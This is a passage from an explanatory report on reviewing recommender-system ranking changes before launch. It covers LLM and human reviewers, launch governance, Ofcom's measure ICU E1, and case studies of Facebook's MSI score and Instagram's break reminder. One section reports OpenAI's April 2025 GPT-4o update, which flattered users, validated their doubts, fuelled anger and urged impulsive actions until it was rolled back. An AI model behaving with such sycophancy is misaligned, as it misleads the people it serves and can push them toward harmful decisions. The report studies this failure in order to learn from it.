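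Regional experts do the same for local politics and slang. Someone who knew nothing of the conflict would struggle to interpret the violent images in the Indian test account. Even native speakers can disagree, however. In the TikTok audit, agreement between them, measured by kappa, was 0.65 for Italian accounts but only 0.42 for French ones. The service should send each regional question to at least two experts and record where they differ.

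### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read far more sessions than 20 people can, at low cost. Saffari and Pierri spent about $50 to label roughly a tenth of their 36,971 videos, plus some extra ones, in two formats. They had first tested four models against human labels. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received eight frames from each video with its caption and a transcript, and reached a kappa of 0.42. It flagged 52 of the 100 videos that people had labelled harmful and 24 of the 190 they had labelled harmless. In the main sample, the provider's safety filter refused about 1.1% of the videos. Where the researchers could identify the topic, refusals were most common for nudity, so the count leaves out some of the most explicit material.

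That model dates from 2025, but newer ones also disagree with people. *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (2026) compared human scores for the depth of short videos with scores from models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores matched exactly in about 67–78% of cases. Ghasemian and colleagues report that their prompt for detecting conspiratorial or extreme videos found 88% of them, but only 62% of the videos it flagged belonged in that category. The two human annotators had a kappa of only 0.44 before a third person settled their disagreements. A better model cannot fix this disagreement, because people have not agreed on what it should detect.

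Such errors can hide a difference between policies. If a model flags a share s of harmful sessions and a share f of harmless ones, then:

true share = (flagged share − f)/(s − f)

With the error rates from the TikTok test, s is 0.52 and f is 24/190, or about 0.126. A doubling of harmful sessions from 10% under A to 20% under B would appear as a rise from 16.6% to 20.5%. The formula recovers the true shares only if the model has the same error rates under both policies. People therefore need to label a random sample of sessions from each policy, including sessions the model did not flag.

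*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a Pinterest system that combines model labels with probability sampling, in which every item has a known chance of selection. Pinterest checks the labels against a trusted "gold set" and reports confidence intervals. This is a sensible pattern for feed review too, although a gold set of single items would not test whether a model can recognise a harmful sequence.

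Models can also judge two lists of recommendations side by side. *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gave models a written profile of each listener's likely tastes, and this worked at least as well as giving them the raw listening history. A profile also exposes less about the listener than a full history. The paper names "decisiveness bias" as a remaining weakness, which is a model's tendency to pick a winner when a tie would be fairer. Giving the model two lists from the same policy would expose this bias.

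### Whether reviewers can disagree with the system

Human review may be a formality. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Many show automation bias, a tendency to accept a system's advice even when it is wrong, so their approval is not a real check and the oversight policy gives false reassurance about a faulty algorithm. Overseers are also often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review, Green says in a university news item by Hindi (2025), in *Green*.

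Green limits his claim to people who review individual decisions, such as whether to grant someone a benefit. Reviewers at the invented service study a sample to help judge a whole policy, and nobody is waiting for their answer on each session. This is closer to the institutional oversight he recommends, in which an organisation must justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its human checks work. But his reasons for doubt still apply. A reviewer who sees "low risk: 0.03" beside a session may look less carefully, and one who knows that B raised watch time may hesitate to object.

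The service can guard against this by having reviewers judge each session before they see a model's label or any test result, which Green suggests can help. Reviewers also need the whole session and enough time to watch it, since five minutes would cover only a quarter of a 20-minute session. They should not report to the product head whose target depends on the launch, and managers should agree beforehand which findings would delay the launch. Ofcom's *Evaluating recommender systems in relation to illegal and harmful content* (2023) recommends regular evaluation over one-off exercises. Regular evaluation would also show whether reviewers become less attentive over time.

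The most direct way to test the reviewers is to hide 40 extra sessions with known problems among the 800, made from test accounts so that they expose no real user. If reviewers catch 36, a clean report is some evidence that policy B doesn't have these kinds of problems. If they catch only 20, they have probably missed about half of the similar problems in the real sessions, and the service should fix the review before relying on it.

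## Reviewing a ranking change before launch

By the end of the invented service's test of policy B, engagement has risen, but so have bad experiences, and reviewers have watched a sample of sessions. Somebody has to weigh these results together in the launch review. The outcome will depend partly on arrangements the company made long before, such as who attends, what they get to read and whose objection can stop a release.

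### Sorting changes by risk

A full review might take a dozen people several days. If engineers propose 2,000 ranking changes a year, or about 40 a week, most can't get a full review, so the service first has to choose which ones do.

The amount of code in a change is a poor guide to its risk. Halving the penalty for "not interested" alters a single number, but in the earlier example it was enough to put the street quarrel above the cooking lesson. The service does better to sort changes by what they could do to users:

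| Route | Changes that take it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Bug fixes and speed improvements that leave almost every sampled feed as it was | Software, with spot checks by people |
| Standard | Changes to the ranking that pass every guardrail and use no new target or data | A data scientist and a trust and safety specialist from outside the team |
| Full | New targets or weights, changes aimed at under-18s, failed guardrails, and anything a reviewer has doubts about | The launch review |

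Policy B takes the full route because it replaces the whole policy and its rise in bad experiences breaks a limit.

Engineers who want a quick release have a reason to call their change routine or split it into several small ones, so they shouldn't decide which review it gets. Software can rank the feeds of a few thousand sampled users with and without the change and count how many of the top 20 videos differ. The service can also treat all changes from one project in the same quarter as a single change.

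Letting software approve routine changes leaves people more time for the hard cases. But the software's rules cover only the risks that its writers foresaw, and much of its information comes from the people who want approval. An engineer who speeds up the search for candidate videos may honestly answer "no" to "Does this affect children?", without knowing that the faster method finds fewer videos made for them. People should therefore re-examine a random sample of the automatic approvals. If 2% of those approvals should have gone to a human reviewer, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

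### The evidence pack

Before the meeting, everyone reads the same evidence pack. For policy B, it should describe what the engineers changed and why, and show the guardrail results next to the engagement results, each with its confidence interval. It should have separate results for teenagers and heavy viewers, the session reviewers' completed sheets, and a plan for undoing the launch. It should also include a few whole sessions, since people who have read only averages may not realise what an evening on B is like.

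The data scientists should fill in a template that the service fixed before the test, and the pack should list any measure on it without a result as "not measured". For example, the survey may have too few answers from teenagers to rule out a rise of 0.2 points, and reviewers who see only a list of passed checks would not know that.

Evidence from analysts can also be removed before it reaches decision-makers. One example is a July 2023 chat about figures that lawyers had removed from an Instagram presentation. The Los Angeles Times identifies the writer as Francesco Fogu and reports that the lawyers worried executives might later have to testify about the data. Fogu noted that children were more than twice as likely as adults to see dangerous content and to suffer bullying and harassment. He felt that staff were "purposefully omitting stats that could help them properly assess the situation"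 and thought the figures could change the outcome of the discussion.

The chat contains one employee's view of what the lawyers did. Meta said the states had taken their evidence out of context, and it settled before a jury could assess the claim.

Lawyers can have good reasons to limit who sees a document, including users' privacy. They also face a dilemma, because a company that measures harm carefully creates more evidence that a court may later use against it than a company that never looked. But the executives who approve a launch can't weigh harm figures they haven't seen. The invented service could let its lawyers restrict who else receives a figure, but not let them withhold it from those executives. Anyone who removes something from the pack should have to leave their name and a reason in its place.

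### Who attends and who may block

The review of policy B needs the engineer who built it, the product head, the data scientist who ran the test, someone from trust and safety, one of the people who watched the sessions, and someone who knows how children use the service. Companies can let the whole group decide, or give the decision to one person, with or without a veto from a separate safety team.

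A standing committee brings several kinds of knowledge to each decision, and its members remember what happened after earlier launches. Its weakness is majority voting. Suppose five members each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a particular harm. There is an 83% chance that at least one of them notices it, but only a 16% chance that three or more do. Unless the members who notice can persuade the others, the committee will usually approve the change.

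Giving each member a veto would instead block too many harmless changes. If each of the five wrongly objected to 5% of them, together they would block about 23%. The calculations assume that members judge independently, which they won't if the product head opens the meeting by praising the watch-time result. Members should write down their views before anyone speaks.

A single accountable owner can usually decide faster than a group and can't blame a bad decision on a vote. Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026), a consolidated draft of the British regulator's codes, recommends that every service name one person who must explain and justify its handling of illegal harm to its most senior governing body. For large services and those with several kinds of risk, it also recommends written statements of what each responsible senior manager does. But an owner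 knows only what other people choose to pass on, and the obvious candidate is often the head of product, who wants the change to launch.

A separate safety team with a veto doesn't share that interest, but it has a different bias. People will blame it for a harmful launch but seldom for blocking a useful one, so it may refuse too much, or it may hardly ever refuse because each refusal loses it goodwill. Product teams may also come to regard safety as another department's job and bring their changes to the safety team late. For large services with several kinds of risk, Ofcom recommends a function that independently checks whether safety measures are working and reports to the governing body or an audit committee. This lets safety staff bypass the product managers, but it doesn't let them veto launches.

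The invented service would do best to combine these arrangements. The committee advises, and an owner with no watch-time target makes the decision and signs it. The head of trust and safety, who is separate from any legally required compliance officer, may put a launch on hold for two weeks. Only the chief executive can lift the hold early, and must give reasons in writing. A temporary hold suits most objections better than a permanent veto because they begin as suspicions that a little more work could confirm or rule out.

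Pay can undermine any of this. Moehring and colleagues observed that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. Suppose the product head at the invented service earns a bonus if watch time rises by 5% over the year. Policy B alone would provide two-fifths of that increase. Even an honest product head is likely to look harder for flaws in the survey than in the watch-time figures. The service could make the bonus depend on staying within every guardrail as well, but the product head would then have a reason to want weaker guardrails, so someone else would have to set them.

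Former Meta data scientist George Volichenko told jurors at the Meta trial that his team had been working to reduce the time young people spent on the app, according to the Los Angeles Times. He said the company forbade the team to make the safety settings the default for teenagers because it feared they would then spend less time there. Meta's general position is that it took steps to protect children. If Volichenko's account is right, Meta rejected the change because it expected the change to work, so a better experiment would not have helped.

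### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide what to do with an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. Test results were good, but some of its experts were uneasy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of what followed.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's behaviour and of skills such as mathematics and coding. It also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model in informal "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number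 of users in an A/B test that tracked their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used it.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The company considered withholding the update based only on the testers' concerns, but launched it because users had responded well.

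OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce this behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

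OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". Its early explanation was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's account also points to a weakness in the A/B test. Thumbs-up ratings were both a new training signal and one of the measures of success, so the test partly measured the kind of approval the model had just been trained to get. The invented service avoids this by using one survey to rank videos and a different one to judge launches.

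OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as possible reasons to stop a launch. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of proxy measurements or qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance. It concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. OpenAI made these promises within days of the rollback, so they are not evidence of how it decided later launches.

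Although GPT-4o is a chat model that writes its own answers, and a recommendation policy chooses among things other people have made, the decision before launch had the same form as the one about policy B. Overall user figures supported a release, a few experienced people had doubts, and users' approval did not show whether the product was good for them. The invented service had one advantage over OpenAI, which had no figure for sycophancy equivalent to the service's survey, a direct measure of bad experiences that showed a rise.

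How much weight should such an unease carry? Suppose that 5% of the changes that reach this stage are seriously harmful in a way the metrics miss, and that testers say something feels off for 60% of the harmful changes and 15% of the harmless ones. Then:

chance of harm after a warning = (0.05 × 0.60)/(0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 0.17

A warning from testers raises the chance of serious harm from one in 20 to about one in six. The change is still probably harmless, but a risk that large would justify holding the launch for a week while testers try to describe what bothers them and analysts design a test for it. If testers complained about 60% of harmless changes, the same rate as for harmful ones, their warning would carry no information.

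In hindsight, OpenAI's testers look more reliable than the company could have known at the time. The public heard about their unease because the launch went badly, but testers may have been just as uneasy before launches that went well. A company needs records from many launches to find out how often its testers are right.

### Ofcom's measure ICU E1

British regulation gives companies one standard for such records. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services that carry users' content to protect people from illegal material, and Ofcom publishes codes that recommend ways to comply. Measure ICU E1 in Ofcom's *Draft Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services*, which the government laid before Parliament in December 2024, covers tests of recommender systems. The first codes came into force in March 2025, according to the UK government's *Explanatory memorandum* to later amendments.

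The first clause, E1.1, sets out which services the measure covers. They must test their recommender systems on the live platform and be at medium or high risk of at least two of nine kinds of illegal harm:

- terrorism
- child sexual abuse images, or links to them
- encouraging or assisting suicide
- hate
- harassment, stalking, threats and abuse
- drugs and psychoactive substances
- extreme pornography
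- intimate image abuse
- foreign interference

There is no minimum size, so even a small service with two of these risks is covered, but only if it runs such tests before releasing its changes.

Under E1.2, the provider should produce and analyse safety metrics whenever it tests an actual or proposed change to the recommender's design. The metrics are meant to show whether the change would make users in the United Kingdom more likely to encounter illegal content than the existing version does (E1.3). The provider should count the items that it identifies as illegal, or as breaking its own equivalent rules, after a complaint made during the test. For each item, it should record impressions (the number of times users were shown it) and reach (the number of different users shown it), or equivalent measures.

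Impressions and reach can lead to different conclusions. Suppose policy A showed an illegal video 6,000 times to 5,000 people, and policy B showed it 6,000 times to 1,500 people. Impressions are equal, but B showed the video to fewer people, an average of four times each. Adding up the reach of several videos counts some people more than once, so a service that wants the total number of people exposed has to remove the duplicates.

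These metrics depend on complaints, which few people make. The invented service can reduce the problem by pooling complaints from users on both policies, then counting how often each policy showed the illegal videos that the complaints helped identify. Otherwise B could look worse because its users complained more. The comparison would still miss illegal videos that nobody reports, and a single popular video could decide the result. If complaints led moderators to 12 illegal videos, 11 with 100 impressions each and one with 6,000, the popular one would account for about 85% of the impressions counted.

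Under E1.4, the provider should be able to process complaints about suspected illegal content, run the test for long enough to receive them, and keep the information it needs for the metrics. Ofcom doesn't specify how many days the test should last, but a short test can miss many complaints. Suppose half of all complaints arrive within four days of a viewing, half of the rest within the next four days, and so on. Only about 62% of complaints about what people saw during a two-week test would arrive before it ended. Waiting another two weeks would bring the share to 97%. But E1.3 counts complaints made during the testing period, so the service would have to keep the test running or treat the late complaints as an additional measure.

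E1.5 recommends a log of every test. The log should include a description of each version and its design, the safety metrics for each version, and the decision on which one to deploy. Under E1.6, people who develop and test the recommender should have easy access to the log and consult it when planning later changes. This could prevent a new team from repeating an experiment that an earlier team had found harmful.

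ICU E1 sets no limit that a change must stay within. A provider could record that a new version showed illegal content to more people, launch it anyway, and still have followed the measure, so its effect depends largely on whether staff act on what they log. A provider may use other measures instead if it can show that they are as effective. But according to the UK government, the Act treats a provider that follows all the relevant measures as having complied with the corresponding duties.

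The measure also covers only illegal content. Its metrics would not capture a run of diet videos, a quarrel that keeps someone up until 3 a.m., or most of what users call a bad experience. Policy B could meet every recommendation in ICU E1 while giving 80,000 more people a bad experience each week.

Ofcom has been amending the codes. Its consolidated draft of June 2026, labelled as not in force, changes ICU E1 only by adding serious self-harm to the entry on suicide. *Recent Developments Put Online Service Providers In The Firing Line* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that amendments on detecting intimate images took effect on 30 September 2026. On 16 November, Britain's online safety minister announced further amendments in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026). These include action to remove illegal content from children's recommended feeds, and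 to protect children from suspected illegal content while the service assesses it. Parliament has 40 days to object, and the changes would take effect 21 days after Ofcom issues them.

### Recording the decision and the dissent

ICU E1's log includes what the provider tested and chose, but it need not include the reasons or the name of the person who decided. The invented service should add both, along with the engagement results, any missing evidence and any conditions on the launch. Someone who joins the company two years later should be able to understand from the record why a sensible person might have made that choice.

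People who disagree should write their own objections, because a chair who summarises them may turn "I think this will keep teenagers up at night" into "some concerns about wellbeing". A product head who thinks the review has blocked a good change should do the same. Some employees will worry that a written objection could harm their careers, so the service could also let them object through the head of trust and safety, who would know their names but leave them out of the record.

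Everyone should add a prediction that later data can check. For policy B, the product head might predict that the rise in bad experiences will fade to 0.1 points within three months as users get used to the new feed, while the session reviewer predicts that it will reach 0.6. After 50 launches, these predictions would give some idea of whose doubts deserve the most attention. But the record will be incomplete, because nobody can observe what a blocked change would have done. The service can fill part of the gap by running longer tests on a few of the less dangerous changes that reviewers doubted.

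### Staged release and re-examination

OpenAI released its update to everyone in about a day, so by the time the problem was clear, all of GPT-4o's users had the new version. A staged release gives a new policy to more people step by step and checks the guardrails at each stage. For a change like policy B, the invented service might use these:

| Share of users on the new policy | Minimum time | What this stage can add |
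|---|---|---|
| 10% (2 million) | 4 weeks | Detects smaller rises in rare harms |
| 50% (10 million) | 8 weeks | Gives creators more reason to adapt, and spreads any hostility more widely |
| 98% (19.6 million) | Until the re-examination | Leaves a holdout of 400,000 people for long-run comparison |

The first stage includes enough people to detect a 10% rise in the number who watch past 3 a.m. every night, while the two-week test did not. The survey would also be more precise. If the service invited all two million people, and as many on the old policy, a 5% response rate would give 100,000 answers from each group and a margin of error of about 0.17 percentage points on the difference. A measured rise of 0.4 points would then be clearly above the limit of 0.2. The second stage is harder to interpret because worse videos or more hostile comments would affect both groups. The service should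 therefore also compare each measure with its level before the release.

The team should write down its stopping conditions before the first stage, when nobody yet has a success to defend. The engineer on duty should be able to return users to the old policy without calling a meeting, but only the launch review should be able to resume the release. Frequent checks will cause some false alarms, but it is still reasonable to make stopping easier than resuming, because a mistaken pause only lowers watch time slightly for a few days.

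Every approval should also set a date for re-examining the change. If a change takes a month to reach half its full effect, it will have reached about 88% of it after three months. The invented service could therefore review a change three months after it reaches 98% of users. The review would compare the holdout with everyone else, and the results with the recorded predictions. Someone other than the original owner should lead it, since the owner has a reason to conclude that the launch was a success.

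Re-examinations are easy to postpone when engagement looks healthy, so missing the date should have a consequence. The strictest would be to end the approval and return everyone to the old policy. That would give the product team a strong reason to hold the re-examination on time, but the old policy might no longer work well after months of new videos, and users would suffer for an administrative failure. Blocking the team's other launches until it has held the re-examination would be more sensible.

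Policy B is not ready for even the first stage, because its proposers have not shown that any rise in bad experiences is within the limit. The head of trust and safety puts it on hold, and the product head's objection goes into the record with the survey result. The owner now has two weeks to decide whether to drop B, change it or release it despite the failed guardrail.

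## Deciding whether to override the optimiser

The optimiser would choose policy B because B raised watch time. An override is a human decision to block, reverse or constrain the optimiser's choice. Here the owner of the launch decision has to weigh 20 million extra minutes of viewing a day against, if the survey holds for all users, 80,000 more people having a bad experience each week. People who accept both numbers can still disagree about the launch because they may follow different decision rules.

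### Four decision rules

The most permissive rule is to launch unless a test proves harm. It suits small, reversible changes whose effects the service measures well, such as a new thumbnail size. Most changes do little damage, and a company that makes 2,000 a year would make little progress if it waited for certainty about each one. But a weak test rarely proves harm, so B would probably have launched after a survey with only 5,000 answers on each policy. The rule also gives product teams a reason to keep their surveys small.

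A company can instead trade harm against engagement at a stated rate. B would add about 2.3 million hours of viewing a week, or 29 hours for each extra person with a bad experience. If the company required at least 100 hours per person, B would fail. Two teams with the same results would get the same decision, and critics could see the rate and dispute it. But a large enough gain would justify any amount of harm. At the same rate, a policy that added 10 million hours a week could give 100,000 more people a bad experience and still pass, even if all of them were 13 years old.

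Fixed limits, such as the service's guardrails, prevent that, because no gain can make up for breaking one. They work best for serious harms and for small groups whose losses would barely show in a total. However, they can let a tiny difference in harm decide the outcome, regardless of the benefits. If the service knew every effect exactly, it would accept a useless policy that raised bad experiences by 0.19 percentage points and reject a very popular one that raised them by 0.21. Limits also cover only harms that someone thought to measure. For example, OpenAI had no measure of flattery when it launched its GPT-4o update.

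The last option is to name a person who can block a launch on their own judgement. That person can act on a harm that nobody has measured, or on a pattern that looks wrong before anyone can explain why. But they might also block whatever they dislike, or give way because they have to keep working with the product head. Outsiders can't easily tell from a single decision whether the person used good judgement or did one of these things.

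### The probability of harm that justifies a hold

Suppose the owner could express gains and losses in one unit. Let G be the gain from launching if the suspected harm is not real. Let H be the net loss if it is real, after subtracting any good that the launch would still do, and let p be the probability that it is real. Holding the launch gains and loses nothing, so the expected value of launching is:

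(1 − p)G − pH

The owner should hold the launch when this is below zero, which is when:

p > G/(G + H)

If H is nine times G, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The table gives some others.

| Net loss if the harm is real | Hold when the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|
| One-nineteenth of the gain | 95% |
| Equal to the gain | 50% |
| 9 times the gain | 10% |
| 99 times the gain | 1% |

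A reviewer who holds a launch only when 95% sure it would be harmful is acting as if a harmful launch were one-nineteenth as bad as a needless hold. That is hard to defend if the harm would be worse than an annoyance.

For policy B, the probability of real harm is fairly high. With 38,400 survey answers on each policy, and no reason beforehand to expect one size of effect over another, the chance that the true rise exceeds the limit of 0.2 points would be about 92%. The survey could overstate the rise if B made unhappy users more willing to answer it. If the owner thinks there is an even chance that this explains the whole gap, the probability of real harm falls to about 46%, which is still far above 10%.

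The owner will have more trouble with G and H. Almost all of B's extra viewing came from 5% of users, and nobody knows how much of it they were glad of. If they were glad of all of it, one bad experience would have to cancel out 292 hours of enjoyable viewing for H to be nine times G. If they were glad of a tenth of it and the rest was worthless, one bad experience would have to cancel out only 29 hours.

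A broad survey question counts both an app crash and a run of videos that triggers an eating disorder relapse as bad experiences. The crash doesn't cancel out 29 hours of enjoyable viewing, but the relapse outweighs far more than 292 hours. The owner therefore needs to know what the 80,000 cases consist of before choosing a value for H.

### Who is harmed, and whether it can be undone

The total also doesn't show who bears the harm. If all 80,000 people are among the million users whose viewing rose, and those users started at the average rate, their chance of a bad experience in a given week has tripled from 4% to 12%. These users get the extra viewing as well as the harm, so the service could ask them whether they want that trade-off. A policy that increased viewing among adults by giving teenagers more bad experiences would be much harder to justify.

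Delay changes the calculation, because the owner can usually wait for better evidence. Suppose B would run for a year, and a larger survey could settle the question in four weeks. If B is harmless, waiting costs one-thirteenth of G. If B is harmful and its damage is permanent, launching now costs the whole of H. Waiting is better when:

p > (G/13)/(G/13 + H)

With H at nine times G, that threshold is a little under 1%. Suppose instead that the service could launch B immediately, run the same survey on live users and undo everything if the result was bad. Launching would then risk only one-thirteenth of H, and waiting would lose one-thirteenth of G. Because both are divided by thirteen, the threshold returns to 10%.

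Whether the service can undo the harm matters more here than whether it can undo the software change. Boredom with a repetitive feed ends when the old policy returns, but a relapse into self-harm may not. Waiting can also hurt people. If B recommended fewer scams, each week of delay would expose users to more scams, and the owner would have to count that in G.

### The objection that no common unit exists

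Nobody has shown how many hours of cooking videos make up for a girl being bullied for a week, and many people would find the question offensive. Philosophers call two values incommensurable when no single scale can measure both. If viewing and bullying are incommensurable, G/(G + H) has no meaning, and a company that assigns numbers to G and H anyway is making a moral choice and presenting it as a calculation.

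Launching B accepts one more bad experience for every 29 hours of viewing, and holding it rejects that exchange. Neither choice implies that the owner has a general exchange rate in mind or ought to apply the same rate next time.

A better reply is to use the formula backwards. The owner then only has to judge whether a bad experience outweighs the threshold at which the decision would change. With a 46% chance of harm, holding B is right if a bad experience outweighs about 63 hours of enjoyable viewing, or about six hours if users were glad of only a tenth of the extra time. Most people would say that a week of bullying outweighs 63 hours and that an app crash doesn't outweigh even six. They would disagree about a mildly upsetting video, and more arithmetic won't settle that.

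The objection therefore rules out a single exchange rate for everything, but it still allows rough comparisons among minor harms. A fixed limit is better for grave harms. Someone still has to choose that limit, but they don't have to claim that enough watch time would make up for exceeding it.

### Facebook's feed from 2018 to 2020

Facebook's changes to its main feed show what happens when a company sets a fixed limit on engagement instead of harm. Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed. The extracts journalists published may leave out some of the company's better reasons.

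In 2017, Facebook users were commenting, liking and resharing less, and staff feared that people would eventually leave. The company responded with a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that staff built the first version in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful, and studied how likes and comments affected people's posting. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a longer comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then adjusted the total for the relationship between the people, such as by multiplying it by 0.3 for strangers.

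Mark Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice, writing in January 2018 that he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more from it. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for them than talking with friends. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the less public motive of reversing the fall in engagement.

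The change worked by the company's usual measures. The decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly improved. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent fell, while a 2019 research note cited by Metz lists time spent on the feed among the gains. But when Facebook surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt the quality of their feeds had gone down.

People outside and inside the company then raised concerns. That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive complained that a divisive post about white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, while articles on animals and self-care did poorly. In a November memo, Facebook staff reported that links with more negative comments got more clicks, and that this pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. In April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party estimated the change had led it to increase its share of negative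 posts from half to 80%. Other staff found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

That month, a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Colleagues later focused on downstream MSI, a prediction that raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to share or comment on it. In early tests, weakening its effect on civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

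Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but didn't think the company could "go broad". She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Under that rule, a material loss of MSI would stop a safety change no matter how much harm the change prevented. The rule also used MSI to assess fixes for faults in MSI itself. Staff were arguing that the score counted angry quarrels as meaningful interactions, so a successful fix might lower it.

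The company responded much faster when MSI hurt its user numbers. Metz reports that Facebook found in April 2018 that the score was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries for a mixture of MSI and more video. A loss of users is easier to measure than a rise in outrage, which explains some of the difference, but Facebook took until 2020 to weaken downstream MSI even for civic and health posts.

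Facebook began counting each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017 and cut this to four in 2018. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that by 2019 the company's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Proposals that year to give anger less weight than other reactions failed, one of them at the last minute. An employee later wrote that the "voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types".

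In 2020, Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to 1.5 likes. That September it cut anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. Users then saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no trade-off, though they don't give the sizes of these effects. The staff member's explanation suggests that the delay came partly from a different worry, that Facebook would be passing judgement on emotions. The final choice wasn't purely about harm either. Metz quotes a July 2020 document in which staff asked the communications department whether zero or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable".

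Some critics thought the press had overemphasised anger. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that the extra weight applied to all five new reactions, and calls the harm an unintended consequence. People also clicked "love" about 26 times as often as "angry", which supports the critics' view. But a weight can do damage that its designers didn't intend, and Facebook kept this one after its own researchers had identified the problem.

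Facebook says that MSI was based on substantial research and was not a "sea change", because the feed had already used likes, comments and shares. A spokeswoman told Metz that the company tested versions of it three times before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the company has a team to find and reduce such problems. Spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, many of which are older than Facebook. Stone is surely right, but the company's researchers had made the narrower claim that the ranking rewarded outrage.

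In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects, the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits.

Facebook sometimes compromised, as when it released the weaker demotion of posts that users considered "bad for the world", accepting some harm to keep some engagement. The published accounts include no rate, agreed beforehand, for how much harm it would accept for a given amount of engagement.

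### Instagram's break reminder

The refusal George Volichenko described at the Meta trial in August 2026 was about Take a Break, a feature that suggested a ten-minute pause once a session passed a set length. Users had to switch it on themselves. Volichenko joined Instagram's wellbeing team in April 2022 and soon studied how many teenagers used the feature.

NDTV Profit's *Ex-Meta Staffer Says 99% Of Teens Shunned Early Safety Tool* reports that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users had switched on the break reminder and then taken the break, and that a later review put the figure at 0.2%. An internal document shown in court gave 1.8%, according to NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026), but that figure may include teenagers who had the reminder on and ignored it.

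In 2021, Mosseri wrote publicly that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. Use could still be very low, because 90% of the 1.8% who set them is only about 1.6% of all teenagers. Mosseri agreed in court that Meta had never disclosed the 1.8% figure.

Volichenko testified that Instagram considered turning the reminder on by default and letting users switch it off, but rejected the idea because it would hurt core metrics. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volichenko described a fear of large declines that several levels of leadership would have had to explain to their superiors. He also said his manager told him not to worry about low use, because the team existed "partially to protect the company against the upcoming lawsuits".

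Meta denied the states' allegations. Under cross-examination, Volichenko agreed that the small percentage still represented hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and that not every teenager would find the feature useful. Mosseri testified the next day that the reminders had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped", and that he wished Instagram had fixed the feature sooner. He considered the low early use "entirely moot" because Meta made the feature a default for teenagers in late 2024. A lawyer for the states replied that the change came after the states had sued. Associated Press' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) reports that Mosseri also objected to judging the company by one feature among many.

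A default might not have helped much. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* describes an unpublished survey of 1,000 teenagers and their parents by Meta and the University of Chicago, which found that common parental controls, including time limits, had little measurable effect on compulsive use. But trying the default would have burdened users little, since a teenager who disliked the reminder could have switched it off. By the reasoning behind the threshold, even a modest chance of benefit would have justified a test. If Volichenko's account is right, the leaders who refused were mainly considering what the company would lose.

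That loss depends partly on competitors. If Instagram interrupts teenagers and TikTok doesn't, some may switch to TikTok, and Instagram will lose viewing without anyone sleeping more. The settlement that ended the trial allows for this. Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit, but the default drops to one hour if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

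### Overriding on weak evidence

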